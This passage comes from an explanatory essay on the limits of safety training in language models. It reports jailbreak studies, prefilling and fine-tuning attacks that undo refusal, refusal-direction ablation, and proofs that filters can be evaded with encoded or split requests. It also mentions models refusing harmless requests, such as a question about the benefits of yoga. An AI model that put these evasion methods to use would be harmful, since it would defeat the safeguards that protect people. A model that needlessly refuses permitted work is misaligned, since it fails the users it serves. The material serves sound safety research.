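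2. The quantities p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, gives a proper set of probabilities: p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
3. Written in terms of p*, the objective becomes β log Z − β Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p*(y)].

Training cannot change Z, which depends only on the starting model, the rewards and β. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between p and p*, which is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*. The best possible result of the training is therefore p*, where each reply's probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β).

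*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as an update of belief, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence. An exponential is never zero, so any reply that was possible before training is still possible afterwards. Replies that were impossible also stay impossible, which is one reason to keep dangerous knowledge out of pretraining. Rafailov and colleagues' own method needs no separate reward model, but it has the same ideal solution.

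### A worked example

Suppose someone asks for help with a crime. The starting model would give a harmful answer 60 percent of the time and refuse the other 40 percent. The reward is −1 for the harmful answer and +1 for the refusal, and β is 0.2. The harmful answer then has a weight of 0.6 × exp(−5), or about 0.004, and the refusal has a weight of 0.4 × exp(5), or about 59. After training, the model gives the harmful answer about once in 15,000 replies.

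Someone who could draw ten thousand replies to this request would have roughly an even chance of getting the harmful one. But the developer could halve β, which would cut the rate to about one in 320 million. A remainder that small hardly matters in practice, so the non-zero probability is not the main problem when the reward is correct. (A smaller β does, however, let the model drift further towards whatever the reward model overrates.)

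The result is very different when the reward model fails to recognise the harm, perhaps because someone has disguised the request.

| How the reward model scores the replies | Harmful answer | Refusal | Chance of a harmful answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| It recognises the harm | −1 | +1 | 0.007% |
| It sees no difference | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| It takes the harmful answer for a helpful one | +1 | 0 | 99.6% |

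When the two scores are equal, training suppresses nothing, and the trained model behaves just as the starting model did. The case in the last row is worse than no training. It is also realistic, because developers want helpful answers to harmless requests and train the reward model to penalize needless refusals.

The full objective also averages over only the requests in the training set, so it doesn't constrain how the model responds to kinds of request that the set leaves out. Those responses depend on how the training happens to generalise. Even if a developer optimised the objective perfectly, they would have no assurance about how the model would handle such requests.

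*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes a similar view, based on research on reasoning that found reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. On this view, safety training makes harmful output less likely, but a suitable trigger can make it more likely again.

Making a behaviour rare can still be very useful. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model does, so a model that almost never behaves harmfully gives later training little harmful behaviour to reinforce. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) tested this in an environment that rewarded harmful exploitation. Two models with about seven billion parameters and no safety training learned the harmful exploitation, while safety-trained chat models of the same size showed little or none. The direction of the effect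 depended on the environment's design, so safety training does not always give this protection.

### The *Jailbroken* experiments

By early 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models extensively against jailbreaks, but people kept finding new ones. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes.

The first weakness is called competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can word a request so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or writing an unlikely continuation of the text. The model may then answer because its other training outweighs its safety training.

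The second cause they identified was mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand many requests that resemble nothing in its safety training, and it may answer them as if they were harmless. In the worked example, this corresponds to a request that the reward model scores wrongly or that the training set leaves out.

Wei and colleagues used the two causes to design new attacks and tested them alongside existing ones. They tried 30 methods, including a control that sent each request unchanged. Their main targets were OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which they could reach only through a chat interface, like ordinary users.

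The first test used 32 harmful requests drawn from the two companies' own adversarial testing, which the safety training should have covered. The second used 317 requests that GPT-4 had generated and that both models refused when asked directly. The researchers did not see these requests until they had collected the data, so they could not have tailored the attacks to them. To reduce costs, they tried only the three strongest attacks on this larger set. They read the replies themselves and counted an attack as successful if the model gave an on-topic answer to the harmful request.

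| Share of harmful requests that succeeded | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 requests, sent unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| 32 requests, best single method | 94% | 84% |
| 32 requests, any of 28 methods | 100% | 100% |
| 317 requests, best single method | 93% | 89% |
| 317 requests, any of 3 methods | 96% | 99% |

The rows that count any method are the most relevant to a determined attacker. The strongest single methods combined several simple ideas that were much weaker alone. This makes defence harder, since a few simple ideas can be combined in many ways.

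To check their explanation, Wei and colleagues altered two of the attacks so that they no longer made the model's objectives conflict. The success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22 to 6 percent for one attack and from 25 to 0 percent for the other. This supports competing objectives as a cause, at least for those attacks. The evidence is indirect because the companies did not publish their training data or the models' internal workings. Wei and colleagues also did not score answers for correctness, so the figures measure how often the model failed to refuse, not how much practical help an attacker received.

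Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role play. One popular role-play attack succeeded on 75 percent of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude. Wei and colleagues write that all role-play attacks failed on Claude, although their detailed results include a popular one that worked on about 9 percent of requests. The training had blocked role-play attacks completely or almost completely. But it had also made Claude refuse a harmless question in the same style, and other methods still worked on every request.

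One kind of disguise succeeded on 34 percent of requests with GPT-4 but only 3 percent with the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually could not understand the request. GPT-4 could read the disguised text but had not learned to refuse it reliably. Role-play attacks worked better on the smaller model, so scale had reduced some weaknesses while adding others.

### The claim about safety by design

From these results Wei and colleagues concluded that safety training methods are often not safe by design, because "even their idealized execution still leads to exploitable vulnerabilities", and that more data and scale cannot fix the problem. They took the phrase "safe by design" from *Safety Through Design*, but they use a different test from the engineers'. A perfect guard would pass Wei and colleagues' test but fail the engineers', because the hazard would still be there.

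Wei and colleagues base their argument about competing objectives on the training objective itself. OpenAI's objective for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, included the KL penalty and another term to keep the model good at predicting ordinary text. It therefore built in a trade-off between safety and pretraining, regardless of model size. They suggested that a full solution might require bringing human values into pretraining.

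The algebra supports only part of this. The penalty guarantees that the starting model keeps some influence, but that influence shrinks very fast as β falls. Halving β in the worked example made the harmful answer about 22,000 times rarer. Where the reward is right, a developer can make the influence of pretraining as weak as the application requires, though the model will get somewhat worse in other ways.

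Mismatched generalisation is harder to fix, because no value of β helps where the reward is wrong or the training set has no relevant examples. More data can cover a gap once someone has found it, as the role-play case shows. But a more capable model understands more kinds of request, and each new kind may need its own training data. Wei and colleagues also thought that safeguards would have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Experiments are needed to show whether safety training can keep up with capability, and researchers have since looked inside models to see what the training changes.

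### The first few words of a reply

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. They called this shallow safety alignment.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" reports a test of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, on 330 harmful requests. The model opened 96 percent of its replies with one of two stock refusal phrases. When the version without safety training was made to start its replies with a refusal, its share of harmful replies fell from 69 percent to as little as 2 percent. That version could already continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by changing how replies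 begin.

That shortcut fails when a reply gets past its opening. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the safety-trained model went on to produce harmful content 42 percent of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57 percent of the time.

Qi and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. The probability of a whole harmful reply is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training reduces the first probability to zero, the product is zero, even if the second is still one. The model then looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests, but it would complete the harmful reply every time if something supplied the first token.

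Ordinary training data do little to prevent this. People who write example answers do not start explaining a crime and then stop and refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model soon begins nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, so it almost never produces the harmful continuations that the reward model would penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical account of a similar effect. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, the model already predicts the rest of it well, even before safety training, so the later tokens contribute little to that training.

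The ideal solution does not require shallowness. Suppose that once a harmful answer has begun, the starting model is a thousand times more likely to continue it than to break off, and that a reply that breaks off earns the same reward as an immediate refusal. Suppose also that the rewards and β are those of the worked example. The odds of continuing then fall from 1,000 to 1 to about 0.045 to 1 (1,000 × exp(−10)), so the ideal model would break off about 96 percent of the time. The trained Llama model broke off far less often. In this respect its training was more like the bypass at Flixborough, where better work would have helped, than like the tank at Bhopal.

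Better training helped. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama model further with 256 harmful requests, using examples in which a reply starts to go wrong and then recovers. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness, and it lost little general quality. When a reply already began with five harmful tokens, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42 to 3 percent, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57 to 4.5 percent. The training helped less against an attack that searches automatically for text that defeats refusal, where the success rate fell from 37 to 18 percent on one set of requests.

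*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that the order of training examples also matters. Presenting them in stages raised its measure of suppression between tokens 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0, on average across three models. In *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, O'Regan (2025) reports that Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, considers deeper alignment necessary but not sufficient.

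Qi and colleagues also showed how quickly further training can undo refusal. When they trained the original Llama model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5 to 88 percent after six small adjustments. A hundred examples are far too few to teach a model chemistry, computer crime and fraud, so the model must already have had most of the capability. In a similar test, limiting how much training could change the first few tokens of the model's replies kept the rate below 5 percent. A company that runs the training service can impose such a limit, but someone who has downloaded the model can leave it out.

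Deeper alignment therefore makes the guard stronger and harder to bypass without removing what lies behind it.

### Refusal as a direction inside the network

As a model processes text, each layer holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers think of each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space, so moving a point along one of these directions makes the concept more or less active.

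In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, and in each they found a single direction in the model's activations that controls refusal. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

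They could also make the removal permanent by editing the model's parameters. Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter model, once edited, answered 84 percent of a standard set of 159 harmful requests. Results for Meta's Llama 2 models depended heavily on the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. The edited 7-billion-parameter version answered 23 percent of the harmful requests with Meta's default instructions and 80 percent without them. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave the instructions out.

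The edit did little damage to other abilities. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 percent on a broad knowledge test, down from 79.9, and 90.8 percent on school mathematics, down from 91.2. Scores on a truthfulness test fell by one to four points in the largest models of each family.

The attack's small side effects matter more for the engineering question than its success. A lawn mower's blade still cuts after someone removes the metal deck, because the deck plays no part in cutting. In these models, refusal was nearly as separate from the capability it restricted. If safety training had removed the knowledge, the models would have had no useful information to give once refusal was taken away. However, the test requires access to the model's parameters, so the danger it shows applies mainly to models that anyone can download or that someone has stolen.

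Arditi and colleagues warned that their result might not extend to larger or proprietary models, and that the direction might represent something like "harm" rather than refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) complicated their account by finding a distinct direction for each of the 11 kinds of refusal it compared. The kinds shared a common core, and additional features shaped the style of each refusal.

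*Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions in a model's activations for recognising harm and for refusing. They concluded that a model can still register a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harm in a model's activations become clearer as a harmful reply goes on, if they are measured at certain special tokens rather than at the reply's own words. Developers could use these signals to trigger another safeguard when refusal fails.

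### Reasoning about the rules before answering

Early chat models had to begin their answer at once. Reasoning models first write out a chain of thought, where they can work through the request. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to use this for safety by teaching the model the written safety rules directly. Older methods used such rules only to label good and bad answers, so the model had to infer the rules from examples.

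OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful but not yet trained for safety. It gives this model requests along with the relevant rules, and collects replies whose reasoning refers to the rules. It then removes the rules from the requests and trains the model on the requests and replies, so that the model learns to recall the rules without being given them. Finally, it trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has access to the rules to score the answers.

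Reasoning before answering addresses both causes in *Jailbroken*. The model can detect that an instruction conflicts with a safety rule, and it can work out what a disguised request means before deciding whether to answer. In OpenAI's published example, the o1 model decodes a disguised request, identifies the trick, compares the request with the policy and refuses. Wei and colleagues had predicted that larger models would give attackers more to exploit because they can read more kinds of disguise. In this example the same ability helped the defence, which counts against the idea that greater capability must widen the gap between what a model can do and what its safety training covers.

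OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while also refusing fewer harmless requests. Earlier training often improved one of these while worsening the other, as with Claude v1.3 and role play.

Reasoning also changes where refusal happens. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which had received deliberative alignment. They generated several chains of thought for each of 1,946 requests and several answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed much more than answers from different chains, so the reasoning influenced whether the model refused.

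The quality of that reasoning varied. In a model that had learned to reason by copying a larger one, whether it complied could depend on the first sentence of its reasoning. Two first sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually. Removing a refusal direction still made all four models more compliant, but it worked less reliably than in older chat models and typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tasks by 5 to 30 percent. Refusal in these models is more entangled with general ability, so it is harder to remove without damaging that ability.

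A model can keep some of its original behavior after safety training. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used larger reasoning models to teach six small models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to reason about safety. Each trained model's unsafe replies resembled its starting model more closely than its safe replies did. The trained models were also inconsistent. For many of the requests on which a model failed, more than half of eight new attempts produced a safe reply.

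Pathmanathan and Huang used this to improve safety. They sampled eight replies and kept the one least like the starting model. The attack success rate fell by 28 to 35 percent on average across three tests, but the model lost some general ability. The pattern fits the algebra, in which the old probabilities remain a factor in the new ones. However, it was observed in small models that learned by imitation, and it may be weaker in the largest systems.

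OpenAI has also changed what it rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that judges the safety of the answer instead of the apparent intent of the request. It penalizes unsafe answers in proportion to the severity of the harm and rewards whatever help is safe. GPT-5 was safer than the earlier o3 model on requests with both harmful and legitimate uses, and its remaining failures were less severe, which Kletz would have called moderating.

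### How later models perform

Recent models refuse nearly all undisguised harmful requests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76 percent of such requests in English. The rate was 99.06 percent with extended reasoning and 98.45 percent without it, a difference within the stated margins of error. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, still had high harmless response rates and that its rate of needless refusals was among the lowest of any recent model. These tests are closer to the unchanged requests in *Jailbroken*, which GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 also nearly always refused, than to the attacks in that paper.

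OpenAI reported in its September 2026 safety overview that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from human testers trying to break the model. GPT-6 Astra also refused fewer harmless requests.

Outside testers still find weaknesses. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in June 2026 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful aims. A panel of three other models checked every apparent success. The study found that both Anthropic models resisted most of the attacks, but that their weaknesses were larger than the overall averages suggest.

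Repeated attempts also make attacks more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reported results from the security company Gray Swan for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, in a comparison of how Anthropic and OpenAI test their models. Adaptive attacks in coding environments succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. If every attempt had had the same independent 4.7 percent chance, a hundred attempts would have succeeded more than 99 percent of the time. The gap suggests that some targets were much harder than others. The reported success rate was zero in a separate setting where the model operated a computer and used extended reasoning. Because the coding figures concern an agent at work, they are better evidence of the value of repeated attempts than of how often a chatbot would answer a dangerous question.

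On this evidence, Wei and colleagues were right that scale alone would not solve the problem, but they underestimated what better training could do. New kinds of data corrected much of the shallowness that Qi and colleagues found, and reasoning let models use some of their added capability to resist attacks. Wei and colleagues' stronger claim, that even perfectly executed safety training leaves weaknesses, still holds for requests that the reward misjudges or the training never covers. Developers can shrink this set of requests but cannot list everything in it, and whether any method could eliminate it is partly a mathematical question.

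A good test result therefore supports only a limited conclusion. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI issued a correction that included a caution about its tests of whether the model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI wrote that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

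## Whether any training method could remove every weakness

Tests can reveal a weakness in a particular model, but only a proof could show that every training method must leave one. The closest proof so far dates from 2023 and relies on a simplified description of a language model. Other theorists have proved limits on how well the filters that developers put around models can work. Real models only partly meet the assumptions of these proofs.

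### Drawing out a rare behaviour

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. This has some basis, since the pretraining data includes both polite and abusive writers. Let w be the probability that a passage comes from the badly behaved source when there is no prompt. Safety training makes w small.

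A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence:

odds of the bad source after the prompt = w / (1 − w) × P_bad(prompt) / P_good(prompt)

The last fraction compares how likely each source was to produce the prompt. Suppose w is one in a million. If an attacker writes sentences that are each ten times as likely to come from the bad source as from the good one, each sentence multiplies the odds of the bad source by ten.

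| Sentences in the prompt | Odds, bad to good | Chance that the reply comes from the bad source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

If the developer makes the bad source a million times rarer, so that w is one in a trillion, the attacker needs only six more sentences. The required prompt length grows with the logarithm of 1/w, so making a behaviour very rare gives little protection under these assumptions.

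The general theorem scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and makes two assumptions about the bad source. Its average score is no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. Its sentences also keep supplying evidence: on average, the natural logarithm of the ratio in Bayes' rule rises by more than d with each sentence, however long the passage already is. For any small number ε there is then a prompt of about

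(1/d) × (ln 1/w + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

sentences that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. In the example d is ln 10, or about 2.3. With ε at 0.01, the formula gives nine sentences after rounding up.

The proof has two steps.

1. Among passages of n sentences from the bad source, the average log-ratio is greater than dn. At least one passage must reach the average, so some prompt is more than exp(dn) times as likely to come from the bad source as from the good one.
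2. After any prompt, the model's average score differs from the bad source's by at most 2 × (1 − w)/w × P_good(prompt)/P_bad(prompt). A long enough prompt makes this difference smaller than ε, and solving for n gives the formula.

Several common defences only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If the developer generates many replies and keeps the best-behaved one, the attacker needs an extra (1/d) × ln(number of replies) sentences, or two sentences for a hundred replies in the example. If the developer adds standing instructions to behave well, the attacker must add text roughly in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for the good source, so the attacker has to write more.

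Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. They could not extract a bad source from it, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and used that copy's writing as prompts. The chat model began to behave badly after about three sentences. Across the behaviours they measured, they roughly estimated that w was between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion, and that each sentence multiplied the odds by 150 or more. The behaviours concerned manner and opinion, such as hostility to immigration, and needed no dangerous knowledge.

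Assuming a mixture is a weak assumption, because any model's probabilities can be written as a sum of two parts. It is a much stronger assumption that one part stays bad after every prompt and that evidence for it never stops accumulating. A model that recovered from any amount of harmful text would contain no such part. Qi and colleagues' training moved a Llama model some way toward that kind of recovery, and the theorem does not rule out further progress.

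The theorem also doesn't apply to a behaviour with exactly zero probability, since no evidence can raise odds of zero. Safety training under the usual objective never reduces a probability to zero, but a model's ignorance can bring it close. Suppose a recipe contains 500 words that an ignorant model would have to guess, each with a one in a hundred chance of being right. The probability of producing the whole recipe is then 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. If each sentence an attacker wrote multiplied the odds by ten, the attacker would need a thousand sentences. The attacker would probably have to write out the recipe to supply that much evidence.

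### Judging text by what it means

A developer might instead add a separate checker for the model's output. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no checker can reliably enforce a rule about meaning, such as "no instructions for crimes". Rules about form, such as a list of banned words, are easy to enforce but easy to get around.

Their first argument concerns computer programs, which language models now write in large numbers. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For any computation, someone could write a program that runs it and then deletes the user's files. That program is harmful exactly when the computation finishes, so a perfect checker for harmful programs could tell whether any given computation finishes. Alan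 Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that tests the even numbers in order from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. It is short enough to read in a minute, but certifying it as safe would have required proving the conjecture, which was still open when the paper appeared.

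Real computers have limited memory and real programs have time limits, so Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to them, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. With a time limit, a checker can run the program for the full time and record what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted.

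Such programs are rare unless someone sets out to write them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe, and watching each one for 128 steps was enough to catch every unsafe program whose status was known. This result is reassuring about programs that are unsafe by accident, but much less so about programs that an attacker designs.

A checker can also be useful without being right about every program. Pérez-Acle cites the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. The verifier admits only programs that it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. Undecidability rules out a checker that never makes mistakes, but it allows one whose only mistakes are rejecting safe programs. A chatbot that erred in the same way would refuse some harmless requests.

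Glukhov and colleagues' next argument does apply to short texts and ordinary computers. Suppose a user asks the model to write its answer in a code that only the user can read. The coded answer is as harmful as the plain one because the user can decode it. Any forbidden text can be encoded as innocent-looking text, so a checker that receives only the output has to block everything or allow everything. The argument depends on the model being able to apply any code accurately, which models in 2023 often could not do without extra tools. It also depends on the checker not having the code, so the strict version does not apply to a checker that reads the request as well as the answer.

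An attacker can get a forbidden result without using codes by asking for it in permitted pieces. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each part of such a program can have ordinary uses, and a user can ask for the parts in separate conversations. A checker that reads one conversation at a time finds nothing wrong with any of them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves the same gap even when it works perfectly, because the model will still answer the harmless requests for each part.

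This helps an attacker most when the parts are hard to make and easy to put together. Someone could spell out a recipe from letters supplied by a chatbot, but only if they already knew the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues therefore think developers have to judge the danger case by case.

### Filters weaker than the model

Developers want a filter to use much less computation than the model it protects, because otherwise it would slow down every reply and add heavily to the cost. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones.

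They assume that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning puzzles that someone can make quickly but that nobody can solve quickly, even with many computers working in parallel. In the best-known version, the solver starts with a number and squares it many times in succession, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two large primes that only the puzzle's maker knows.

In a small example with n = 35, squaring 2 ten times in a row and dividing by 35 leaves a remainder of 16. Someone who knows that 35 is 5 × 7 can use a shortcut. They divide 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by (5 − 1) × (7 − 1) = 24, and use the remainder, 16, as the new exponent. Dividing 2¹⁶ by 35 also leaves 16. The shortcut would still be short for a billion squarings. The puzzle is secure if nobody can find a similar shortcut without the primes, which cryptographers assume but have not proved.

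The attack in the proof works as follows.

1. The attacker makes a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not, and encrypts a harmful request with the solution.
2. The encrypted request looks like a string of random digits. A language model needs random digits to choose among possible next words, so the attacker has one write a harmless text using the encrypted request as its source of chance.
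3. The protected model works backwards from the text to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and follows it.

The filter receives a text that it cannot distinguish from an innocent one without solving the puzzle.

An ordinary chatbot does not carry out step 3, but Ball and colleagues designed a model that does. The theorem therefore shows that no low-compute filter protects every possible model, not that the filter on a given chatbot will fail. Ball and colleagues admit that their model's behaviour may be contrived, but they argue that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, in 2016.

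The *Jailbroken* experiments are better evidence that the problem is real. Their disguised requests did not need time-lock puzzles, yet a filter with the abilities of GPT-3.5 Turbo would probably have missed many of those that GPT-4 could read.

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that check the model's answers. Such a filter can fail even with more computing power than the model if the harm is hard to work out. Their hypothetical example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The proof depends on a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can access. It seems less relevant to weapons instructions, which an expert could often recognise on reading them.

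Work from 2026 has mostly changed the setting rather than refuted the theorems. Ball and colleagues' filters read a text and then accept, reject or edit it. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a weak verifier can instead question the stronger model, which has to prove its answer interactively. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses debates in which two models argue opposite sides before the verifier, which can then oversee computations it could not perform itself. A weak verifier can still be useful because checking a proof can be far easier than finding one. But these methods check answers to precisely defined questions, and the question of whether a chemistry lesson would help a poisoner has not yet been defined precisely.

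Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, prove that designers can split helpfulness and harmlessness into separate requirements, handle each with its own module and combine the guarantees into a secure system. However, someone still has to build a module that guarantees harmlessness. Ball and colleagues' theorems about external filters do not directly apply to the defence described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), because it combines external classifiers with readings of the model's own activations.

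*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) tried to measure how often harmful answers still get through when a safety-trained model is combined with a limited filter. Giving the filter more computation reduced the rate of harmful answers, but the rate levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter. However, the paper identified harmful answers by keywords, so a refusal that repeated a dangerous word might have counted as harmful, which may partly explain why the rate levelled off above zero.

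### Existence and cost

In their main theorem, Wolf and colleagues prove that a short successful prompt exists, but not how long an attacker would need to find it. That time matters, just as a combination lock is useful because finding the right combination takes time. They partly answer the question by proving, under an extra assumption, that most sufficiently long passages from the bad source will work, so an attacker with access to such a source hardly has to search. Anyone can approximate one for a downloadable model by retraining a copy, as Wolf and colleagues did, but this is harder for a model that stays on its developer's computers.

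Ball and colleagues' theorem about prompts depends on the filter having less computing time than the model. With as much time as the model, the filter could find the request hidden in the prompt.

Developers can make attacks harder in ways the theorems leave out. Wolf and colleagues suggest limiting the length of prompts. In the worked example, a limit of five sentences would hold the odds at 1 to 10. But attacks on Llama 2 needed only about three sentences, and many people use chatbots to read long documents.

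Monitoring is more promising. Suppose again that a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, and that each unsuccessful attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of getting the account banned. An attacker with one account has about a 9 percent chance of succeeding before the ban (0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01)). With ten accounts the chance rises to about 61 percent, so bans work best when new accounts are hard to get. Bans can't stop someone who has downloaded the model, and they do little to stop someone who perfects a prompt elsewhere and uses it once.

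Glukhov and colleagues likewise want developers to treat the problem as computer security, where access controls and user monitoring limit damage that nobody can rule out. Monitoring across conversations is also the natural response to a request split into pieces, although an attacker can spread the pieces over several accounts.

Engineers routinely accept safety devices that they cannot prove will never fail. A relief valve might stick, but a plant can still be safe enough if sticking is rare and the damage would be limited. The lack of a proof that safety training removes every weakness is therefore a poor reason to reject it. The comparison fails in one respect, because anyone can copy a published jailbreak, while a valve that sticks in one plant does not make valves stick elsewhere.

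### Which safeguards the results cover

| Result | Covers | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt can draw out a rare behaviour (Wolf and colleagues) | Safety training, standing instructions, picking the best of several replies | Behaviour that is absent, or a classifier that can block every reply |
| No checker is right about every program (Glukhov and colleagues, Pérez-Acle) | Any safeguard that judges programs by what they do, including trained refusal | Cautious checkers that reject whatever they cannot verify |
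| Permitted pieces can add up to a forbidden result (Glukhov and colleagues) | Any safeguard that judges one conversation at a time, including trained refusal | Monitoring across conversations |
| A weak filter can miss a hidden request (Ball and colleagues) | Prompt filters outside the model that have less computing time than it does | Safety training, and filters that read the model's activations |

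Only Wolf and colleagues' theorem is mainly about training. It also covers picking the best of several replies, because that method always returns a reply, but it does not cover a classifier, which can return nothing. The theorem is therefore a reason to add safeguards outside the model. Ball and colleagues conclude from their own results, by contrast, that judgement has to be part of the model itself. The two conclusions are compatible, and neither theorem rules out using both kinds of protection. An attacker would then need a prompt that revives the bad behaviour and also gets past the filter.

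None of these results proves that every training method must leave a weakness. Wolf and colleagues come closest, and their argument applies to methods that make a behaviour rare without removing it, as most current safety training does. Even if a method did remove every weakness, proving that it had would be a separate problem. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker can confirm that a program breaks a prohibition by watching it do so, but cannot confirm by watching, for every safe program, that the program will never break it.

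Removing dangerous knowledge would largely avoid Wolf and colleagues' theorem, because a prompt cannot easily draw out what the model never learned. It would be less effective against requests split into pieces, since a model trained without any text about a weapon may still be able to explain the ordinary chemistry and programming needed to build one.

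## Removing dangerous knowledge from the model

Kletz's rule that what you don't have can't leak applies closely to a language model that never learned the dangerous material. Developers can keep the material out of pretraining, try to remove the knowledge afterwards, or train the model so that the knowledge collects in a part they can delete.

### Filtering the training data

Data filtering takes place before the model exists, usually in four steps:

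1. The developer chooses a domain to remove, such as the study of dangerous viruses.
2. A program scores every document in the training collection for how likely it is to belong to that domain.
3. The developer drops the documents that score above a threshold, and often replaces them so that the collection stays the same size.
4. The developer pretrains the model from scratch on the result.

A low threshold catches more of the dangerous documents but also discards more harmless ones.

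In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted to remove what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, which is close to the knowledge a bioweapon would require but safe enough for public research. Their filter began with a list of key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 percent of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed. A small classifier could then read the rest and readmit those that mentioned pathogens harmlessly. The whole filter used less than 1 percent as much computation as the training.

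The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.4 percent of the main collection and 9.4 percent of the more specialised one used at the end of training. With the classifier, the loss from the specialised collection fell to 5.0 percent.

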